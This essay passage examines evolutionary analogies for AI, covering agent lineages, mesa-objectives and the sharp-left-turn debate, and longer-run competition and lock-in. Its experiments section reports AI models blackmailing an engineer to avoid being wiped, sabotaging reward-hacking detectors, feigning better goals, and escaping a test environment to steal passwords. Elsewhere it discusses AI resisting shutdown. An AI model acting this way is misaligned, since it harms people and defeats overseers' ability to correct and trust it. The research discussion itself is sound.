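Rana and Singh want regulators to look beyond how capable a model is and ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" The first four of their five properties cover copying, heredity, variation and differences in fitness. The fifth, access to outside computers and services, affects how far the agents could spread and whether their owner could still stop them.

One example is an agent that processes a company's invoices. It reads emails, checks each bill against an order and prepares payments for a manager to approve. On busy days it starts temporary helpers. After each job it updates a file of notes, which every helper reads. The table shows how the agent fares on the five properties. It also shows how the results change if the company installs software that compares agents across departments each night, copies the notes of the fastest and deletes the rest.

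| Property | Agent as installed | With nightly selection |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new agents | Temporary helpers only | Yes, every night |
| Passes on prompts, memories or code | Yes, through shared notes | Yes, through the winners' notes |
| Produces variation | Yes, when it edits the notes | Yes, and departments' notes drift apart |
| Some variants do better | No, all helpers read the same notes | Yes, faster agents' notes spread |
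| Reaches outside systems | Email and accounts only | Email and accounts only |

As installed, the agent learns but has no competing lines of descent. Nightly selection creates them, and notes with instructions to skip a slow fraud check may spread because they save time. This is still breeding, since the company chose speed as the test and can turn the software off. The company would lose control if the agents could obtain their own computing power and start copies there, so that their numbers depended on how well they did this.

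The five properties can therefore identify a lineage, but not who controls it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has most of them but is still a breeding program. Rana and Singh address control through separate rules for release. Agents may not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised, every variant must be signed and revocable, and developers must test that shutdown works in unfamiliar conditions. Developers of high-impact systems would also record which prompts, memories and model changes each agent came from. These records would give investigators some of what Ofria had, at least until an agent escaped them. The proposal is untested, and its thresholds are prohibitions and requirements rather than measured levels of danger.

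### Telling selection from copying

A rapid rise in the number of copies would be alarming, but it would not by itself meet Lewontin's conditions. Suppose investigators find that 100 copies of a program have become 10,000. If the copies are identical, the investigators have found only copying. If some copies carry a change, investigators would need to see that those copies leave more descendants than the others under the same conditions, and that the descendants inherit the change. They would also have to rule out luck, because a variant can spread by reaching a large, poorly defended network first. Evidence of selection would be much stronger if the same kind of change spread in several unconnected networks.

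Investigators could also run early and late versions in the same sealed test environment and count which leaves more copies, as Ray did with pairs of his programs. If the late version consistently leaves more, it has improved at copying, though investigators would need records to tell whether selection caused the improvement or the AI redesigned itself. A removal tool that caught 99% of copies in January but 90% in March would be the equivalent of antibiotic resistance, provided that the tool had not changed, no programmer had updated the copies, and most of the March survivors descended from the few that escaped in January.

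## Using human evolution to predict AI's goals, speed and cost

Humans are the only known case in which natural selection has produced general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason about almost any subject. Some forecasters treat the evolution of the human brain as a precedent for AI training, and use it to predict what goals a trained system will have, how suddenly its abilities will grow and how much computation it will take to build.

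### Contraception as a warning about goals

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how AI training could similarly produce models whose goals differ from what they were selected for. It focuses on models that are optimizers, which search through possible plans or actions for ones that score well by some internal standard. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, a training program searches for good weights, and the resulting model may or may not search for anything itself.

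If the model does search, its internal standard may differ from the training objective that programmers chose. Hubinger and colleagues call this internal standard the mesa-objective. Nobody chooses it, and any standard that led to good scores in training could end up in the model.

Suppose an AI is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An AI that heads for doors and one that heads for red things will score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the AI that heads for red things will skilfully navigate to the furniture. In a real experiment in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end.

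Hubinger and colleagues describe human evolution in the same terms. Most organisms, such as plants, just follow rules that selection has shaped. People make plans to achieve goals other than spreading their genes, so in new circumstances they may do badly by evolution's standard. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say that they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. An existence proof shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often it happens or how large it will be.

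*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) makes a much stronger prediction. Soares expects some AI to begin to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, just as humans built rockets without having evolved to do so. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI's good behaviour will not carry over along with its abilities. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not start pursuing it but instead, as Soares notes, invented condoms.

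Soares thinks an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its goals do, because many different tasks reward the same ways of reasoning accurately. He sees no comparable pressure towards the goals developers intended, since accurate reasoning is useful for any goal. He also expects that an AI trained to accept shutdown will stop accepting it, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

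The prediction is hard to test before it is too late. Soares says that good answers to moral questions from today's models would not reassure him. He points out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up hunger and eat purely to maximise its fitness. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify those levels, which he admits is inconvenient.

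In *If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest why selection might produce the wrong goals. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring, but that would require a brain that understands winter. Mutation was far more likely to produce a simple urge to hide nuts. Likewise, a taste for sugar was easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition, and it worked until people could manufacture sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to find similar shortcuts, and they think the flattery in recent chatbots is an example.

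GPT-4o's flattery is a doubtful example of a goal that departs from the training objective, because OpenAI's training had rewarded the model for pleasing users. The objective was therefore at least partly at fault. Developers can correct a bad objective once they notice it, but a model that has learned the wrong goal from a good objective may keep scoring well.

### What evolution selected for

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution did not train any individual person's values. Genes set up the brain's ability to learn and some of what it finds rewarding, and the brain then learns throughout life. A hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller have similar brains that learned from different experiences, so in AI terms they are two training runs. In the contraception argument, they are instead one trained system that moved to a new environment,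 as a model does when it is released. Pope thinks the way a person's early learning carries over to later life is a better guide.

Pope adds that the brain's learning process doesn't reward genetic fitness itself, and that evolution can't intervene when a child starts learning the wrong thing. AI developers apply their objective directly to the model's weights, and can stop a training run to inspect it. He compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying a car company that used landmines as hubcaps. Its cars exploded, but other manufacturers can avoid the problem by not using landmines.

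*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since some detail of the mechanism almost always differs. That is a fair complaint about Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. But the difference Pope identifies matters to the contraception argument, which depends on a trained system meeting new circumstances. He has shown that the human case doesn't quite have that form. His objection doesn't affect the maze example, because the confusion there between doors and red things arises within a single training run.

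Jacob Cannell disputes the claim that humans failed by evolution's standard. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he points out that humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one. He argues that if AI served human goals as well as human intelligence has served human genes, the result would exceed our best hopes.

Critics answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more children than their neighbours will spread even if it makes the whole species slightly less fertile and the population shrinks. People do badly by this relative standard, since hardly any of them have as many children as they could.

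Cannell is right that the outcome so far has been good for human genes, even though people don't aim at it, as his critics point out. But for predicting AI's long-run effects, the trend in human reproduction matters more than the current population. Much of the growth in human numbers came when people had little control over their fertility. A commenter on Cannell's essay put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady, with many rich countries below that level. Another replied that the people with the most choice tend to have the fewest children. Selection may eventually reverse this trend by favouring people who want large families, but that would take many generations, which is too long to wait for an AI to correct itself.

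Kaj Sotala raises a different objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He imagines breeding moths for light colour, with each copy of the gene for lightness leaving 45 copies in the next generation and each copy of the gene for darkness leaving 32.5. Those numbers are the genes' fitness. They measure how strongly he is selecting for lightness, and it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness. In the same way, evolution selected people for many particular desires, including desires for sex and children.

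On this view, people still want what evolution selected them to want. Limiting family size isn't new. Sotala cites anthropologists' reports that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. In a 2022 survey, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them, so a large majority either had children or wanted them. Sotala concludes that an AI consistently trained to care about human values might continue to do so more reliably than people continue to want children, because evolution also gave people many competing desires.

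A commenter accepted most of these facts but denied that they addressed the worry, which was that old desires would have new effects, as a taste for sugar does in a supermarket, not that new desires would appear. Sotala agreed with this weaker version of the argument, that trained behaviour may have unintended results when circumstances change. He rejects the stronger version, that evolution gives reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its training almost beyond recognition. The human case supports the weaker version well enough, but Soares's argument depends on something close to the stronger one.

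People also disagree about how much a mismatch would matter. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, another essay by Soares, claims that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises the related argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He asks whether people can control AIs' motives and options well enough to use the AIs' work safely, which is less demanding than giving an AI values fit to run the world.

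### Experiments on how trained behaviour carries over

Researchers can now study this question in AI itself. In some of the most relevant experiments, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

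Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced much of the problem in Claude 4 to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests gave it tools and let it act. They think the model responded to this unfamiliar setting by falling back on what it had learned from pretraining text about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Here a single trained system met new circumstances, which Pope says is not what happened in human evolution.

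They then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
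| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because those conversations looked little like the tests. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's published principles, the rate rose to 19%. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from the tests, it misbehaved far more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

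Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new situations, but whether it does depends on what the training teaches. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of how a model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents described. In the maze example, the same rewards also fit more than one goal, but in this study the developers could influence which goal the model learned.

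Bad behaviour can carry over as well. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend its goals were better than they were. When asked to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. Conversational safety training made it behave well in conversation, but not when working as an agent.

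One of the most effective remedies was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The effect of cheating on the model's other behaviour seems to have depended on what cheating implied about the kind of system it was. Natural selection has no equivalent, since a squirrel learns nothing from the reason its ancestors survived.

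A larger study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by Qi, Wright and colleagues, followed in August 2026. It describes a model trained with reinforcement learning on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that were known to allow cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks. But the trained model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it wanted to preserve itself.

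This result is almost the reverse of the contraception example. People understand what evolution selected for but mostly ignore it, whereas this model went to extreme lengths to get the high score its training rewarded. The damage occurred because the score didn't match what the developers wanted. A forecaster relying on human evolution might have looked for a hidden goal unrelated to the reward and missed a model that pursued the reward too aggressively.

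None of these experiments tests a system far more capable than its developers, so they can't settle whether a sharp left turn will happen. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods may become less effective as models improve, and that their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of supervision. A model has more chances to learn what people meant if they continually correct it than if it learns on its own for long periods. Researchers can measure this as developers give agents longer tasks, so it is more useful to track than human birth rates.

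### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Human evolution also leads some people to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities, an argument Yudkowsky set out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago. Yet people have walked on the moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. If a fairly small change in brains made such a difference, a fairly small improvement in AI might do the same. Soares adds that humans broke the animal kingdom's trends in measures such as flying speed, altitude and cargo weight.

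Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that natural selection didn't consistently favour the ability to develop technology. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at science, so selection did little to improve them at it. When our ancestors began to benefit from making tools and learning from each other, selection started to favour abilities it had barely improved before, and large gains came easily. AI developers, by contrast, want useful abilities from the start, so they should find most of the easy improvements along the way. Christiano therefore expected progress to be fast but fairly continuous. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

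His reply is persuasive to the extent that developers know what to aim for. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and many of its other abilities are by-products. Developers might overlook an important ability for years, as evolution did, and then improve it quickly once they noticed it. The disagreement is therefore about how many large, easy improvements developers have missed, which we can't learn by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

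Pope offers a more specific explanation of the human jump. He supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one update to the species in the same time. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. If human culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it will accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. Pope argues that AI training has no similarly large gain available, because developers already spend most of their computation on the learning itself.

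The numbers are only illustrative, since they treat one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Chimpanzees also pass on some tool use, so humans were not the first to have culture, and the important change must have been how much knowledge could build up. One of Pope's readers pointed out that farming societies made another leap long after humans had culture. There is a partial counterpart in AI, where what a model works out during a conversation is usually lost afterwards. A better way to pass on those discoveries could speed up progress, though nobody has shown that the gain would be close to 100,000-fold.

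Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research, which can be studied directly rather than inferred from evolution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Code is a poor measure of scientific progress, however, because a team can write far more of it without learning much more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence on speed is therefore incomplete.

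### How much computation evolution used

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems, mostly tiny worms, were alive at a typical moment, and that each one's nervous system did the equivalent of about 10^4 arithmetic operations per second. Roughly 10^16 seconds have passed since neurons first evolved. The total is

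10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

Cotra meant this as a rough upper bound. Developers could in principle run something like evolution on a computer until it produced intelligence, and any better method would need less computation. She gave only about a 10% weight to the hypothesis that training would require this much, and based most of her forecast on estimates from the size of the brain and the way neural networks learn.

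Six years later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the company later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may have used more, but 10^26 is a million-billionth of 10^41.

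In some ways, the comparison makes AI development look more efficient than it is. Kaplan's figure is for individual models, and leaves out failed experiments and earlier versions. Including them would barely change the conclusion, since a million training runs of 10^26 operations each would total 10^32, still only a billionth of Cotra's estimate. More importantly, Claude learned from human text, so evolution had already done part of the work. Claude also doesn't match people at everything, and Kaplan's figure doesn't show how much computation it would take to build a system that does.

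Cotra's bound could be correct but useless for forecasting, because it is far above what developers need for systems that already do hours of programming work. A human lifetime is a closer comparison. Cotra's report also assumed that a brain does about 10^15 operations per second, which comes to 10^24 operations over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. That is within a factor of 100 of Kaplan's limit. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but the result fits Pope's view that AI training has more in common with learning in one lifetime than with evolution.

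### Why every observer finds that evolution succeeded

The upper bound has another weakness, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). It assumes that running evolution again would probably produce intelligence. Evolution did so on Earth, but that does not show it was likely, because any intelligent observers would find the same on their own planet, even if it was very unlikely.

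Suppose that intelligence evolves on either one in ten suitable planets or one in a trillion. If the universe contains enough planets, there will be observers in either case, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, so this finding doesn't tell them which case they are in. But the amount of computation needed to rerun evolution until it succeeds differs greatly between the two. A developer would need about ten reruns on average if the chance is one in ten, for a total of 10^42 operations, and about a trillion reruns if it is one in a trillion, for a total of 10^53.

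Some philosophers, however, think that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, simply because we exist. On that view, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom show that the strength of the argument from evolution depends on this unresolved dispute.

They also look for evidence of intelligence evolving where our existence did not require it. Crows and octopuses evolved impressive problem-solving abilities separately from our line of descent, which suggests that some of the steps towards intelligence are not extremely unlikely. But these animals share early ancestors with us that already had neurons, so they provide no evidence about how hard it was to reach that stage, and neither developed science.

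Observation selection affects the argument about goals too. Cannell acknowledges that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing and died out, the survivors would still belong to a species that hadn't. He answers that we might then expect to find ruins on Earth from earlier civilisations, such as those of intelligent dinosaurs, and there are none. But there would also be no ruins if no earlier species had become intelligent enough to build anything.

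## Judging whether competition would decide the far future

Some people think that whether training gives an AI good or bad goals will make little difference in the long run. They argue that AI systems will vary, and that the variants that spread best will eventually own almost everything, whatever the first ones were like. The economist Hanson (2003) made this argument in a mailing-list post about advanced life in general. Unless someone gains unified control of the universe, he wrote, "there is simply no such thing as taking over evolution" over long periods, and the only natural preferences are those that lead to the most descendants. This claim is stronger than the forecast that competition will make AI products selfish, because it implies that nothing people decide now about AI's values will last.

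### A race between colonists

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had already built a mathematical model of this idea. He wanted to predict how a wave of colonists would spread through space, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. His colonists send out "seeds", spacecraft that land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. At the very edge of the wave, where every oasis is still empty, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

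G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources a colony has for seeds when it launches them, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. R grows the longer the colony waits.

Suppose one colony waits 100 years and launches 2,000 seeds, while a rival waits only 90 years and launches 1,000. If one seed in 1,000 survives, the first colony founds two new colonies and the rival founds one. The rival's line doesn't grow in number, but it gains ten years with every hop. After 1,000 hops it is 10,000 years ahead and reaches every new oasis first. In the same way, a hastier line can overtake any frontier colonists who found more than one colony each. The frontier therefore ends up with colonists who move as fast as they can while leaving, on average, exactly one surviving successor.

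Such colonists put all their resources into the race. If better shielding raised a seed's chance of survival from one in 1,000 to one in 32, they would use about 32 times as many resources to make the seed. Colonists who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling into charcoal and ash.

But in Hanson's model, frontier colonists ignore resources that can't support fast growth, much as a wildfire leaves slow-burning trunks "mostly untouched". Slower colonists with other preferences could follow and use those resources. A second wave from the same starting point, moving at 79% of the speed of the first, would cover about half as much volume as the first, since volume grows with the cube of distance. Hanson says that leaving out these slower waves is perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. He also left out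 property rights and other kinds of coordination between colonies.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in a 1998 exchange that competitive pressure might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out. Most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, so what happens there matters a great deal.

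### Losing what people value

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applies the argument to minds instead of spacecraft. He imagines uploads (computer emulations of human brains) that can copy and edit themselves. An upload that earns more can pay for more copies, so uploads that only work multiply faster than those that spend part of their time on friendship, art and play.

Bostrom also describes how the same loss could happen gradually. Uploads might hand over one mental function after another to specialised software that does it more efficiently, until nothing conscious remains. Civilisation could grow richer and more complex with nobody to enjoy it, even though no one had wanted this.

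The AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned this kind of pessimism in December 2025. He said that human values came out of fierce competition for survival (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). A model that predicts such competition could never produce creatures like us must therefore be wrong somewhere.

Millidge is right that competition doesn't always destroy what people care about. However, human values evolved under conditions that digital minds might not share. Parents who loved their children left more descendants because human infants need years of care, but a program that can copy an adult mind has no infants to raise. Bostrom suggested that music and humour may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake displays of ability. Minds that could inspect each other's records would have less use for such displays.

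Hanson's and Bostrom's forecasts both require several conditions to hold at once. Variants must keep appearing and must pass on their differences. Competition must stay open and last for enough generations. Holding other values must also put variants at a real disadvantage, since otherwise selection would not remove those values.

### Copying a goal without errors

Living things make mistakes when they copy their genes, so even a population of identical organisms will eventually vary. Digital minds could avoid this. Suppose an AI's goals are in a file. A standard formula turns the file into a fingerprint of 256 binary digits, and even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated fingerprint. After each copy, the AI computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the original. There are 2^256 possible fingerprints, or about 1.2 × 10^77, so the probability that a randomly corrupted copy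 passes is

1 / 2^256 ≈ 10^-77

If a trillion corrupted copies appeared every second for a trillion years, about 3 × 10^31 in total, the expected number to pass the check would be about 3 × 10^-46, which is effectively zero. The AI could replace each copy that failed with a good one from a backup.

The check protects against accidental changes, but not against anyone who can replace both the file and the stored fingerprint. That could include the AI itself, if it comes to think that its goals should change. The check also confirms only that a copy matches the original, so it will preserve a goal that was wrong from the start.

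Whatever goals current AI models have are spread through the same weights as their knowledge, not stored in a separate file. Further learning changes those weights by design, so it could change the goals too. Even a goal stored unchanged in a file can have new effects in new circumstances. An instruction to protect "people" might work well for centuries and then depend on whether uploaded minds count as people.

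More importantly for the argument about selection, faithful copying prevents new variants from arising by accident but doesn't stop existing variants from competing. In Lewontin's flask, both strains of bacteria passed on their division rate perfectly, and the faster-dividing strain still took over. Similarly, an AI with an incorruptible goal would keep that goal for as long as it lasted, but faster-spreading rivals could still crowd it out.

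### How many generations there would be

The number of generations over which selection can act depends on how far colonists travel at a time. *Space races* notes that settlers in Hanson's model make short hops and so go through many generations, while settlers who launch directly at distant targets would go through only a few.

If the frontier advances four billion light-years, colonists would need 400 million generations with hops of ten light-years, or four with hops of a billion light-years. A type of colonist that starts as 1% of the population and leaves 1% more descendants per generation than the rest would need about 462 generations to reach half the population. After four generations, its share would be 1.04%.

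The philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason to take long hops seriously in his essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. A civilisation that could collect this energy might claim most of its future territory in one or two generations. But *Space races* cautions that the long-range model isn't designed to maximise speed, so competing settlers might behave differently.

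Even if space settlement involved few generations, many could pass on Earth beforehand. Software that copied itself once a day would go through 462 generations in about 15 months. If uncontrolled selection is going to shape the values of future space settlers, much of that selection could happen before the first ship leaves.

### Whether other values slow anyone down

Carl Shulman has argued that valuing things other than expansion may put a civilisation at almost no disadvantage in a race through space. He compares two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The "Locusts" care only about expanding, while the "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with happy lives. A Eudaimonian probe can expand exactly as a Locust probe does, with one extra instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim.

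A self-copying probe already has to carry fuel, machinery, an AI, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge. Shulman suggests that the extra instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. It would then fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years, less than it might gain or lose through chance differences in the distances between stars.

Even a trillionth would matter if the race went on forever, but it would end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away and only those within a few billion light-years are within reach. Hanson agreed that patient colonists who controlled a large part of the frontier could end up with a large part of what was left, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient person.

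Shulman's reply is strong against the assumption that selection must favour beings who value only expansion. It works for values about what to do after the competition to expand is over, but some values limit how a civilisation competes. A civilisation that refuses to dismantle planets with life on them, or to create workers that suffer, is at a disadvantage everywhere it expands. An upload in Bostrom's scenario that wants to spend time with its friends today is also at a disadvantage.

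Patience also helps the Eudaimonians only if they can keep what they have claimed. If attacking a star system is easier than defending it, they may have to keep putting all their resources into weapons, and never reach the stage at which they can spare any for happy lives.

### Ending the competition

Bostrom argued that only a "singleton" could reliably control evolution in his scenario. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. It needn't be a dictator or even a government. His examples in *What is a Singleton?* include a superintelligent machine that nobody else can threaten, a set of values that all advanced cultures come to share, and a moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment, so that others benefit from joining.

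A singleton could still let minds vary and compete, but change which traits selection favors by taxing those that only copy themselves. A binding treaty among several powers could do the same. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police AIs to obey a treaty, provided that each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm this, but nobody can yet read an AI's weights that reliably.

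Hanson (2008) accepts that coordination could change the outcome. He wrote that how our descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. They would have to coordinate before probes leave, because no central authority could catch a probe that had left years earlier at close to the speed of light.

He is more sceptical of permanent control. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier work, he says that even a power that dominated our civilisation would meet expanding aliens in about a billion years. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants a permanent guarantee, but for most purposes a billion years is long enough to count as deciding the future. And if defence is easier than attack, the meeting might only determine where the border between the two civilisations lies.

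Hanson also objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and to limit competition between values. The objection is fair, since an institution that can stop harmful selection can also stop people from correcting its mistakes. MacAskill recognises the danger. He thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be cruel, and that nobody could make them defend their views.

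### Whether early choices would last

Many values and institutions have looked permanent and then disappeared. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, would change this. Lock-in ordinarily means that some values or institutions persist for a very long time because nothing can displace them. Finnveden and colleagues define it more broadly, as a point after which there is much less uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out.

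They conclude that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values and to run institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. As MacAskill summarises the method, a dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution would:

1. build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal
2. give that AGI control of the police and armed forces, or make their machines obey it
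3. store copies of it in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all
4. reload the original from time to time to check that later versions, which have gone on learning, still serve the same goal

The last step addresses goals that change through learning, a problem that a fingerprint can't solve. MacAskill compares this step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. The method depends on the first step working, and developers don't yet know how to give an AI a goal that precisely. The method would also be vulnerable to a worldwide catastrophe or a stronger outside power.

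MacAskill argues that several historical causes of change could disappear at about the same time. In the past, rulers died, each generation rejected some of its parents' beliefs, and new inventions upset old powers. But a digital ruler would not have to die, people may be able to choose the values of the AIs that succeed them, and there may eventually be little left to invent. He argues that history could settle into one state even though it has always been in flux, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then stops in one slot.

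A regime wouldn't need all of this on its first day. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Ten such periods would add up to 10,230 years. Success depends on the risk of losing power shrinking as the periods grow. If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, they have only a 35% chance of lasting through ten. If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

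In a comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, one reader argued that redesigning minds should make the world less stable because it resembles faster evolution, and that those who lock in their values "will lose to those who keep the ability to change". This conflates changing methods with changing goals. A company can replace every machine it owns and still aim at profit, and an AI could similarly adopt each new technology to pursue an old goal. The reader would be right if competition favoured particular goals and no one had the power to stop it.

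MacAskill thinks settling space could make early choices last even without a world government. If defenders have a large enough advantage, whoever first claims a star system can keep it indefinitely, and the first division of territory will shape every later one. He admits that past defensive advantages, such as those of castles, were always temporary. A lasting one is plausible across interstellar distances, but nobody has shown that technology will favour defence.

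In a Forethought podcast episode in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed a much earlier stage of this race. They considered why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use, and whether the country could then shut its rivals out of space. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack and Davidson also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but not use it.

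A lead in rockets gained through ordinary commerce could affect who makes the first claims in space, though it wouldn't amount to control of the galaxy. Forethought's proposals for keeping options open include rules for space and explicitly temporary commitments. An agreement with an expiry date could restrain a race without permanently fixing anyone's values, as long as no one becomes strong enough in the meantime to prevent it from expiring.

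### Competition between institutions

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a related argument about the coming decades in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument is about competition between companies, governments and cultures, and it doesn't depend on any AI being selfish or disobedient.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, an institution that keeps people in charge will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. People would lose influence as institutions stopped depending on them, even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked. The losses could also reinforce each other. Workers who lose their wages have less political influence, so they are less able to stop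 companies from lobbying for laws that speed up the replacement of workers.

Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and many are less accountable to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one. Existing institutions can therefore do much to keep a government responsive even when it depends less on its citizens.

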